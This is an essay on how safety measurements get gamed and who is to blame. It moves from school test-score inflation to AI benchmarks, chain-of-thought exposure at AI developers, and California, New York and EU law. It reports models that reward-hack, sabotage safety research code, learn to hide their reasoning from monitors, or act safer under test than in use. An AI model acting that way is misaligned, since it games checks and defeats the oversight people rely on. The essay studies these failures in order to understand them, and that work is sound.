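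Phelps also denies that tests sample only a small part of a subject, and says that test developers write at least one question for every official standard. But Koretz cites a study of state maths tests by Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, which found that over three years New York's eighth-grade test covered 58% of the state's standards and Massachusetts' covered 90%. Even if a test covered every standard, teachers could still teach narrowly, because a test can include only a few of the kinds of question that matter for each standard.

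Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in about 5% of Chicago classrooms. If cheating had been as common in Kentucky and had caused the whole reading gap of 0.75 standard deviations, the classes that cheated would have had to gain 15 standard deviations each, which is absurd. Even if a quarter of classes had cheated, each would have had to gain three standard deviations. Deliberate cheating may have contributed, but most of Kentucky's gap must have had some other cause.

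The national gap is small enough that the same calculation does not rule out cheating. An average of 0.05 standard deviations could come from 5% of classes cheating enough to raise their scores by a full standard deviation. But this is a gap in growth, and cheating that stays at the same level raises every year's scores equally. To sustain the gap, another 5% of classes would have to start cheating every two years, which seems unlikely to have continued for long. Ordinary test preparation would also have to keep spreading or getting more effective, but that could plausibly happen as teachers learn the patterns in a test over several years.

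Phelps argues that coaching has too little effect to matter, citing a review of 21 studies of courses for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The courses raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in maths. Effects of that size could not explain Kentucky's results, but they are larger than the average gap between state tests and NAEP. Teachers also have far more time with their pupils than commercial courses do.

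The disagreement is partly about what to call the same behaviour. If a teacher keeps last year's test and drills pupils on its questions, some of which reappear, Phelps would call it a security failure and Koretz would call it coaching. Whether the teacher acted dishonestly depends on what the rules allowed and whether the teacher knew the questions would return, and neither fact shows up in the scores. Researchers could learn more by tightening security in some randomly chosen districts without changing the stakes. If the gap closed, access to the questions was the main cause, but researchers would still have to find out whether teachers had used that access in good faith.

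### Training on the test task

AI developers face a similar question of where legitimate preparation ends. Most researchers regard training on the test questions as a serious error, but a model can also be fitted to a test in ways that are hard to notice. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three. Examples from a common source can end up in both the training data and the test. Training data can include near-copies of test questions that a search for identical text will miss. Or a team can repeatedly check its model against the same test and keep the changes that raise its score, so that the model adapts to the test without training on its questions.

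In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a practice that they do not consider wrongful. A developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions or school maths problems can add similar material to a model's training without using any actual test questions. The researchers call this training on the test task. They found that newer models did better on two popular benchmarks than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. When they gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing it, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from better preparation for that kind of test.

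Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised the models' preparation and kept the same test, which is a useful alternative to a Koretz-style audit, where the preparation stays as it is and the test changes. Their method shows that a comparison between models was unfair. It does not show that the better-prepared models had learned nothing of value, since a model that has practised school maths may well be better at maths. Because the benchmarks measured capability rather than safety, the result shows how preparation can distort a ranking of safety scores, but not how often it does.

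### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

A clearer case of narrow improvement in safety comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the code of an AI safety research project.

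The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. The training had fixed the problem for people who only chatted with the model, so a developer that ran only the chat tests could have honestly reported that the problem was fixed.

The experiment shows that such a gap can arise, but not how common it is. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the model was more likely to go wrong than one from an ordinary training run. They also found that more varied safety training reduced the misalignment, which suggests that developers can influence s in the worked example. If a team trains its model in chat, as an agent and in long projects, the improvement is more likely to extend to situations the team didn't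 anticipate, though the team can confirm this only by testing some of them.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues studied dozens of chat models that are now old. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could expect better scores on them just by building a more capable model. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress in safety.

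A correlation does not show whether anyone meant to mislead, even though the word sounds like an accusation. A developer might sincerely believe that its safety team deserves the credit. The gain may also be real, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements, which may make its users safer. But the score cannot show whether the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. Greater capability also brings dangers that the benchmark may not measure. For example, Yu and colleagues note that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but might count as less safe, because it could help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce.

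A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either. A test that scored models at random would be unrelated to capability but useless as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues make the same point more generally. Their method can therefore identify benchmarks that need a closer look, but it can't confirm that the others measure safety well.

Yu and colleagues (2026) found that only 33 of 210 safety benchmarks searched for new examples of known kinds of risk. Just five tested for problems that other machine-learning researchers had already documented but safety testers rarely consider. One of these is distribution shift, in which a model does worse on data unlike its training data. Testing for distribution shift is close to testing whether an improvement extends beyond the benchmark, and hardly any of the benchmarks do it. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a model's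 toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

Scores also stop being informative as models approach the top of the scale. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models well. In the worked example, the score would stay at 100% whether the developer fixed the other 75 situations or let them get worse. Small differences near the top may also be due to chance, and the survey cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

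### Policies that companies follow without effect

Many safety indicators describe what a company does, such as whether it has outsiders test its models or protects whistleblowers. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's 2012 paper on organisations, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguishes two ways in which such policies fail. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its stated purpose.

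Suppose a developer promises to give outside testers two weeks with every new model before release. If it skips the testing when a launch is urgent, its practice is decoupled from its policy. Another developer might give the testers their two weeks every time, but only with a chat version of a model that most customers use as an agent. It has kept its promise, and the testers may find real problems that the developer then fixes. But customers can learn little from the testing about the agent they will use, much as the chat tests in Anthropic's experiment provided little information about agentic tasks.

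An auditor with access to company records could catch the developer that skipped its tests but would probably pass the other one. Verifying companies' reports, which the Future of Life Institute cannot yet do for its index, would therefore help with only the first failure. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more accountability, particularly where results are hard to measure. Organisations under scrutiny find it harder to ignore their own policies, so they carry them out and collect evidence of doing so, whether or not the policies work.

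The two failures also differ in what they suggest about intent. A company that publishes a policy it never plans to follow is misleading people on purpose, but a company may also fail to follow its policy because it lacks staff or because one department ignores another. Staff who follow an ineffective policy usually believe in it, and they have records of hard work to support that belief. They may also wait a long time for evidence against it. Schools can compare thousands of pupils' results on a second test, but severe AI accidents are rare, so a developer with an ineffective policy could have the same clean record for years as one whose policy works.

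## Who is to blame when nobody meant to mislead

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally put one of their safety indicators at risk. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The indicator is useful only if training does not reward or penalize what the model writes there. If a grader sees a plan to fake a result and lowers the score, the model may learn to stop writing about such plans while still faking results. Several developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the graders used in training.

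### Reasoning that graders were not supposed to see

Anthropic had described this as its policy more than once. In December 2025, it amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's tests, to make clear that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage them to make their reasoning "appear in any particular way".

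That turned out to be wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that assigns rewards in about 8% of episodes (attempts at training tasks). The error affected tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the exposure had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it.

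Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. A separate bug exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that after noticing that bug, Anthropic should have changed its process to prevent a recurrence. It estimates that a few hours' work would have uncovered the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training.

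Later models had the problem too. The larger error affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, according to a reader's comment on the forum version of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In May, Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 in roughly 0.1% of episodes. Anthropic may have begun training that model before its April disclosure, so these errors do not necessarily mean that it ignored the earlier ones.

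In its criticism, Redwood also praised Anthropic for reporting the problem openly. It noted that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought when arguing that its models were safe, and it did not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake.

OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect such exposure automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had seen the models' reasoning in some of them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

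The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern was a possible rare but important effect. Suppose a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those episodes. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the episodes for a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen in 15 episodes per million. That is too few to show up in averages, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had hidden evidence of this sort.

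The blame for such an accident depends partly on how easy it was to catch. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. The table shows the chance that 100 episodes drawn evenly from all of training would include at least one exposed episode.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
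| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | up to 1.5% | up to 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (smaller bug) | under 0.01% | under 1% |

A reader would almost certainly have found the larger error in an afternoon, provided they knew that graders were not supposed to see the reasoning. To have a 95% chance of finding the smaller bug, they would have had to read at least 30,000 episodes. Redwood adds that this kind of check is harder before a company has trained its first model on a new set of tasks, because there may be no representative sample to read.

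### When ignorance is someone's own fault

Nothing suggests that anyone at either company exposed the reasoning on purpose, so the question is whether someone should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the usual starting point, that people deserve blame only if they acted freely and were suitably aware of what they were doing. Ignorance is therefore normally an excuse. Most philosophers make an exception for people whose ignorance is their own fault, but they disagree about when people are at fault for not knowing.

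Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. The doctor did not know about the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later. On this approach, any blame for the injury has to be traced back to that failure. Most philosophers think that blame for the earlier failure carries over to the harm, though Smith questions this in later work.

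Gideon Rosen asks whether the earlier failure was itself blameworthy. If the doctor had lost track of the date, that too was ignorance, and the doctor is to blame for it only if it came from a further blameworthy failure. Rosen argues that blame must eventually trace back to something a person did while believing that, all things considered, they should not do it. Ignorance rarely seems to begin that way, and it is very hard to tell when it does. Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident in blaming anyone for what they did in ignorance.

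George Sher rejects the idea that blame always requires awareness. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school distracts her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She never chose to put the dog at risk, yet most people would hold her responsible. Sher argues that she is responsible because she had the evidence she needed, and her own attitudes and traits caused her to fall below a standard that applied to her.

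All three approaches are fairly lenient about a first accident. Suppose a developer has a policy of hiding reasoning from graders, and an engineer's bug exposes some of it. Smith would look for an earlier omission, such as never testing whether the policy worked. That omission may have been wrong, but a team can't test everything, and it may have had no reason to suspect this part of the system. Rosen would excuse the team unless someone knew they ought to test it and chose not to. Sher would ask whether the failure fell below the standard for a competent team, and an obscure bug in a new system may well not fall below it.

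Smith's and Sher's approaches both support blame for a second accident, but on different grounds. Once the team has found one bug that exposes reasoning, it has a specific reason to look for others. On Smith's approach, the decision to fix that bug without checking the rest of the system is now a definite benighting act. On Sher's, the team is open to blame because the first bug was evidence it already had.

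Rosen's view may still excuse the team. Suppose a manager considers a wider check but postpones it, honestly believing that the launch date matters more. The manager has not acted against their own judgement, so Rosen would not say they knowingly did wrong. This is hard to accept, and other philosophers have proposed a weaker requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alexander Guerrero's view that people can be to blame for taking an action they realise might well be wrong. A manager who had already seen one such bug would probably meet that condition.

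A second accident may also reveal more about how much the team cares. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes attributionism, the view that ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. Careful people miss things, so one missed bug is weak evidence of indifference. Failing to look for related bugs after finding the first is stronger evidence, though the team might have been overworked or have misunderstood how the bug arose.

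Suppose an outside tester warns a team that its safety score is inflated. If the team believes the tester and keeps advertising the score, it is no longer ignorant of the problem, and even Rosen can blame it if it knows it is doing wrong. It is harder to judge a team that reads the warning and sincerely dismisses it. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick argues against Rosen that people can be responsible for their ignorance without having knowingly done wrong. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. Potter is to blame because he could reasonably have been expected to learn better and failed to do so through vices such as arrogance, laziness and dismissiveness. A team that dismisses a detailed warning because it has always trusted its own score seems to blame for much the same reason.

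Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect someone like Potter to change. Potter does not regard his arrogance as a vice, so from his point of view he has no reason to take his critics seriously. A team that has come to equate its score with safety is in a similar position. Levy's objection may excuse the team's members, but it is a much weaker defence of their company. A company can have someone outside the team examine every serious warning, so that the outcome does not depend on the people least likely to see the problem. Whoever decided not to do this may be more to blame than the team.

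### Many hands

Redwood admits that it is speculating about what went wrong inside Anthropic. It guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing this.

Careful people can still produce accidents under such an arrangement. Suppose that 50 teams each have an independent 2% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Each team could truthfully say it was very unlikely to cause a problem, yet the company would probably have one. If every team halved its risk, the company's risk would still be about 39%. One person checking all 50 teams' work could reduce it much further, but someone would have to assign that job.

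The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, including whether they tolerated an arrangement that was likely to fail. He thought it was unfair to blame whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known or controlled. He also thought it was unfair to blame everyone equally, because those who contributed most would then escape their greater share of the blame.

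Sometimes the blame assigned to each person, even added together, seems too small for the harm. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have made sure they were closed had left, believing that someone was coming to close them, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the idea. The official inquiry concluded that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

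The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge its options, and have enough control to choose between them. If organisations couldn't be held responsible, they argue, people could organise themselves so that serious harm was nobody's fault. An AI developer meets these conditions fairly easily when it decides how to check its training. Blaming the company also doesn't require showing that it intended the harm, which is harder to establish for a group than for a person.

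Blaming the company does not settle how its leaders and staff should share the blame. The engineer who wrote a faulty line of code is the easiest person to identify, but probably had little say over how fast the company released models or how many people checked them. In Redwood's account, the first exposure came from unclear priorities, for which whoever sets them is responsible. Redwood thinks a better process would have taken a couple of person-weeks, and it was also up to managers to grant that time. Inspectors likewise blamed the altered response times at England's ambulance services mainly on their culture.

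Those who set targets from outside, such as governments, large customers and the compilers of safety indexes, can share responsibility too. If a government rewards a single score after experts have told it what the score leaves out, it has helped cause the neglect that follows. But outsiders usually know much less than the developer about what is going wrong. A developer that can see its work getting worse in areas an index doesn't cover can't put all the blame on the index.

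AI may make the problem of many hands worse. A reader of Redwood's post asked whether Anthropic's own model had written the change that caused the larger error, and there is no public answer. If one model writes a faulty change and another approves it, there may be no employee who made the mistake, but people would still have decided how much of the models' work to check. Redwood expects errors like these to become more common as developers hand more of their work to AI systems.

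### Just culture

If people expect punishment for every mistake, they hide their mistakes, and then nobody can fix the cause. Aviation, health care and other industries where errors can kill have tried to solve this with an approach called "just culture". It is not the same as a promise never to blame anyone. In a version that the safety consultant David Marx popularised in US health care, managers respond differently to three kinds of behaviour:

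- Human error is an unintended slip, such as an engineer linking a grader to the wrong file. Managers console the person and change the system so that the slip is harder to make.
- At-risk behaviour is a habit whose danger people have stopped noticing or believe is justified. A team might skip a slow check because it has never found anything. Managers coach the team and remove whatever made skipping the check attractive.
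- Reckless behaviour is the conscious risk-taking that the *Model Penal Code* calls recklessness. Managers discipline the person.

The second category matters most for good-faith failures, because it covers people who are neither blameless nor malicious. The psychologist James Reason recommended a "substitution test", which asks whether another person with the same skills and training would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because a replacement would make the same mistake. If Redwood's guess about Anthropic is right, the engineers would probably pass this test, and the people who could have assigned someone to check would have more to explain.

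Since the 1970s, US aviation has protected people who report safety problems. Reports go to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

The number of reported errors is therefore a poor indicator of safety. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson expected the best-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had higher recorded rates. The likely explanation was that their nurses were more willing to talk about errors. AI developers could be misjudged in the same way. OpenAI looked better than Anthropic on exposed reasoning until it published what its scan had found. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have avoided the mistake or may never have checked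 for it.

A company is only partly comparable to a tired nurse. A nurse gains nothing from a medication error and can't redesign the hospital, whereas a developer may profit from an inflated safety score and can pay for better checks. Outsiders can reasonably respond more mildly when a company discloses a failure, but they should expect more from the company each time the failure recurs.

### When good faith becomes an excuse

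If a company can escape blame by saying it meant well, it has an incentive to spread decisions across many teams, avoid checks that might find problems, and call any problem that comes to light a technical error. It would also be better protected if its staff sincerely didn't know about problems than if they did. It could encourage such ignorance without telling anyone to lie, by promoting people who are confident in its scores.

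Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company is acting in good faith. Redwood's reviewer judged OpenAI's evidence at three levels of trust. OpenAI's conclusions looked very reasonable if the gaps in the evidence would probably turn out in its favour. They looked somewhat weaker if the reviewer counted only what OpenAI had supported with evidence. The evidence was "absolutely not convincing" if the company was choosing what to report in order to persuade readers. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions after seeing an early version of the review, but it kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons, so readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

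The best reply to this danger is that some duties do not depend on motive. A shop that sells contaminated food has to recall it even if the shop did not know about the contamination. A developer that publishes a safety indicator can similarly have duties to check it, disclose serious problems, and correct what it has already told people, whether the developer was dishonest, careless or unlucky.

The duty to check has to be proportionate. It was reasonable to expect Anthropic to find an error that 100 random samples would almost certainly have revealed, but not to read 30,000 episodes by hand. That standard can rise as checking gets easier. OpenAI has shown that a developer can scan its training runs automatically, so a developer that misses a small exposure in 2027 will have less excuse than one that missed it in 2025.

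Both companies disclosed their accidents, and Anthropic also tested for damage after the errors in Opus 4.8. It found that the model's reasoning was about as revealing as that of other recent Claude models, and that Opus 4.8 was among the least able to alter its reasoning on request. Anthropic corrected the February assurance less well. It disclosed the larger error in a report on Mythos Preview and mentioned there that the error had also affected Opus 4.6, so someone who had relied on the earlier report could easily have missed the correction.

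Strict duties could still discourage companies from looking for errors, since a company that searches harder will have more to report. Failing to check therefore needs to carry a heavier penalty than finding and reporting an error. Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a company has checked, such as asking it to publish what it looked for and how many samples it examined, even when it found nothing.

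## Laws that depend on intent and laws that do not

California law excuses an AI developer's wrong safety claim if the developer made it in good faith and the claim was reasonable. The EU can fine developers for carelessness, and US emissions rules define a forbidden device by what it does, regardless of its maker's intent.

### Honest but careless claims in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.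 The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

The exemption protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a developer sincerely announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but has tested it only with a few questions that any specialist would call too easy. The exemption does not protect the announcement, because it is honest but unreasonable. It also does not protect a developer that has respectable test results but privately believes they are wrong. In criminal law terms, purpose, knowledge and wilful blindness would rule out good faith, while recklessness and negligence would normally make a statement unreasonable, so the exemption covers only blameless error.

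A large developer that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The same ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

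The good-faith exemption was a concession to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Other concessions lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Losing the audits may matter more than the exemption, because someone has to discover that a statement is misleading before a court can consider whether it was reasonable. The attorney general will have to rely heavily on incident reports, outside researchers and employees. SB 53 protects employees who manage critical safety risks if they report violations, but legislators removed that protection for contractors.

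The rule is also narrow. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A misleading figure for how often an agent cheats on office work would usually not concern a risk of this kind. But SB 53 leaves other laws in force, including California's older law on false advertising, which covers claims that a business knows are misleading, or would know with reasonable care.

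In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader objects that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another guesses that the exemption makes this less of a worry, since bad faith would be hard to prove in court. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject entirely. But as the first reader points out, nothing requires them to discuss it in interviews or blog posts, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to say less there.

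### A dispute over ambiguous wording

SB 53 also penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own safety frameworks, with no exemption for good faith. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

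OpenAI had treated the model as its first to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at this rating to address the risk of the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. It judged from indirect tests and the opinions of internal experts that the model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI also wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached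 the High threshold for cybersecurity. It applied the high-risk rating anyway, a cautious choice that counts somewhat in favour of its good faith.

The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

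OpenAI complied with its framework only if its reading is correct, however sincerely it believed that reading. If the reading is wrong but reasonable, the exemption might still protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied. It would not excuse the breach itself, because the exemption covers only what a developer says about its framework.

Developers write these frameworks, so a court might be reluctant to let them benefit from unclear drafting. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Reading frameworks the same way would remove one reason to make them vague, although it might also lead developers to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 already requires little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

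California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of December 2026, no public enforcement action against a frontier developer appears to have depended on good faith or ambiguous wording.

However, two states have sued OpenAI over its safety claims. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five OpenAI entities as defendants.

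California's case against OpenAI began with a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in mid-November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

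These are allegations, not findings, and "knowingly" here describes how OpenAI tested its models. Proof that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate would not directly show that it knew its public statements were misleading, but it would make a reassuring statement hard to defend as reasonable.

### New York and the European Union

New York changed the mental-state requirement in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before the law took effect. An earlier version barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to National Law Review. Under that wording, a developer who made a false statement honestly but carelessly would not have violated this rule.

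The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops "knowingly" and copies California's rule, including the exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new ban covers careless claims and is not limited to documents produced under the Act, but it no longer mentions omissions. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

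Both state laws could face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine providers of general-purpose AI models that "intentionally or negligently" infringe the Act, so a fine does not require intent. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

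The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if it finds that the provider broke one of its duties under the Act, such as those on evaluating models and reducing systemic risks, or failed to cooperate with the Commission. A company that misleads the public with a flattering score on its website might not break any of these duties. But if it sends the same score to the Commission in reply to a formal request, the Commission can fine it for carelessly supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

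The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar standard in a 2023 data-protection case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen. It ruled that regulators may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but need not show that its management knew about it. If the same reasoning applies to Article 101, a developer could not avoid a fine by keeping its executives uninformed. It would then matter less whether the knowledge of different employees can be added together, a question that has divided US courts.

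### What a defeat device does

The definition of a defeat device in US emissions rules does not mention the manufacturer's state of mind. Broadly, a defeat device is a part of a vehicle's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in situations that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, for example if the official test substantially includes those situations or if the engine needs protection from damage. Regulators could therefore establish that Volkswagen's cars had a defeat device without first working out who ordered it.

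Knowledge still matters elsewhere in emissions law. The Clean Air Act bans making or selling parts that defeat emission controls, but only if the person "knows or should know" that the parts are for that use. Someone who disables a car's emission controls after it has been sold to a customer violates the Act only if they do so knowingly. Prosecutors must also prove intent for crimes such as the conspiracy Volkswagen pleaded guilty to.

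Civil and criminal rules can apply in sequence, as they did to Fiat Chrysler. In 2019 the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $305 million over software in its diesel vehicles, but denied any deliberate scheme to cheat. The authorities could settle the civil case and have the vehicles repaired without resolving whether there had been one. In 2022 the company's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy and agreed to pay about $300 million more.

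A similar rule for AI might apply to any feature of a model that makes it less safe in ordinary use than under test. This would cover a model that had learned to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to, which a rule based on intent would miss. But a car's emission controls are a distinct system, and engineers can find the code that turns them down. A model that behaves worse outside a test may have no equivalent part, because its good behaviour may not extend beyond the situations it was trained on. A rule that treated every such difference as a defeat device would probably make most developers liable.

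### The three histories under each rule

In the running example, a model's cheating rate on a public test falls from 8% to 1% through recognition, neglect or narrow improvement. Suppose the developer cites the fall as evidence that the model is less likely to evade human control. The state laws then apply, because the claim is about catastrophic risk. The table shows the likely result under each rule, including a hypothetical emissions-style rule for AI in the last row.

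| Rule | Recognition | Neglect | Narrow improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Breach, because staff knew the score was misleading | Breach if the team should have realised that the score overstated safety | Usually no breach |
| Article 101 of the EU AI Act | Fine for an intentional infringement, if the developer broke a duty under the Act or misled the Commission | Fine if carelessness left a required evaluation or safeguard inadequate | Usually no fine |
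| A defeat-device rule for AI | Breach, whoever knew about it | Usually no breach, because nothing turns safe behaviour off | Depends on whether the limit of an improvement counts as a defect |

It is harder to establish what a company knew, and when, if an engineer tuned the model in secret and an executive published the score in good faith. Neither state law specifies whose good faith counts. A court that considered only the executive's would reward companies whose executives are not told about problems.

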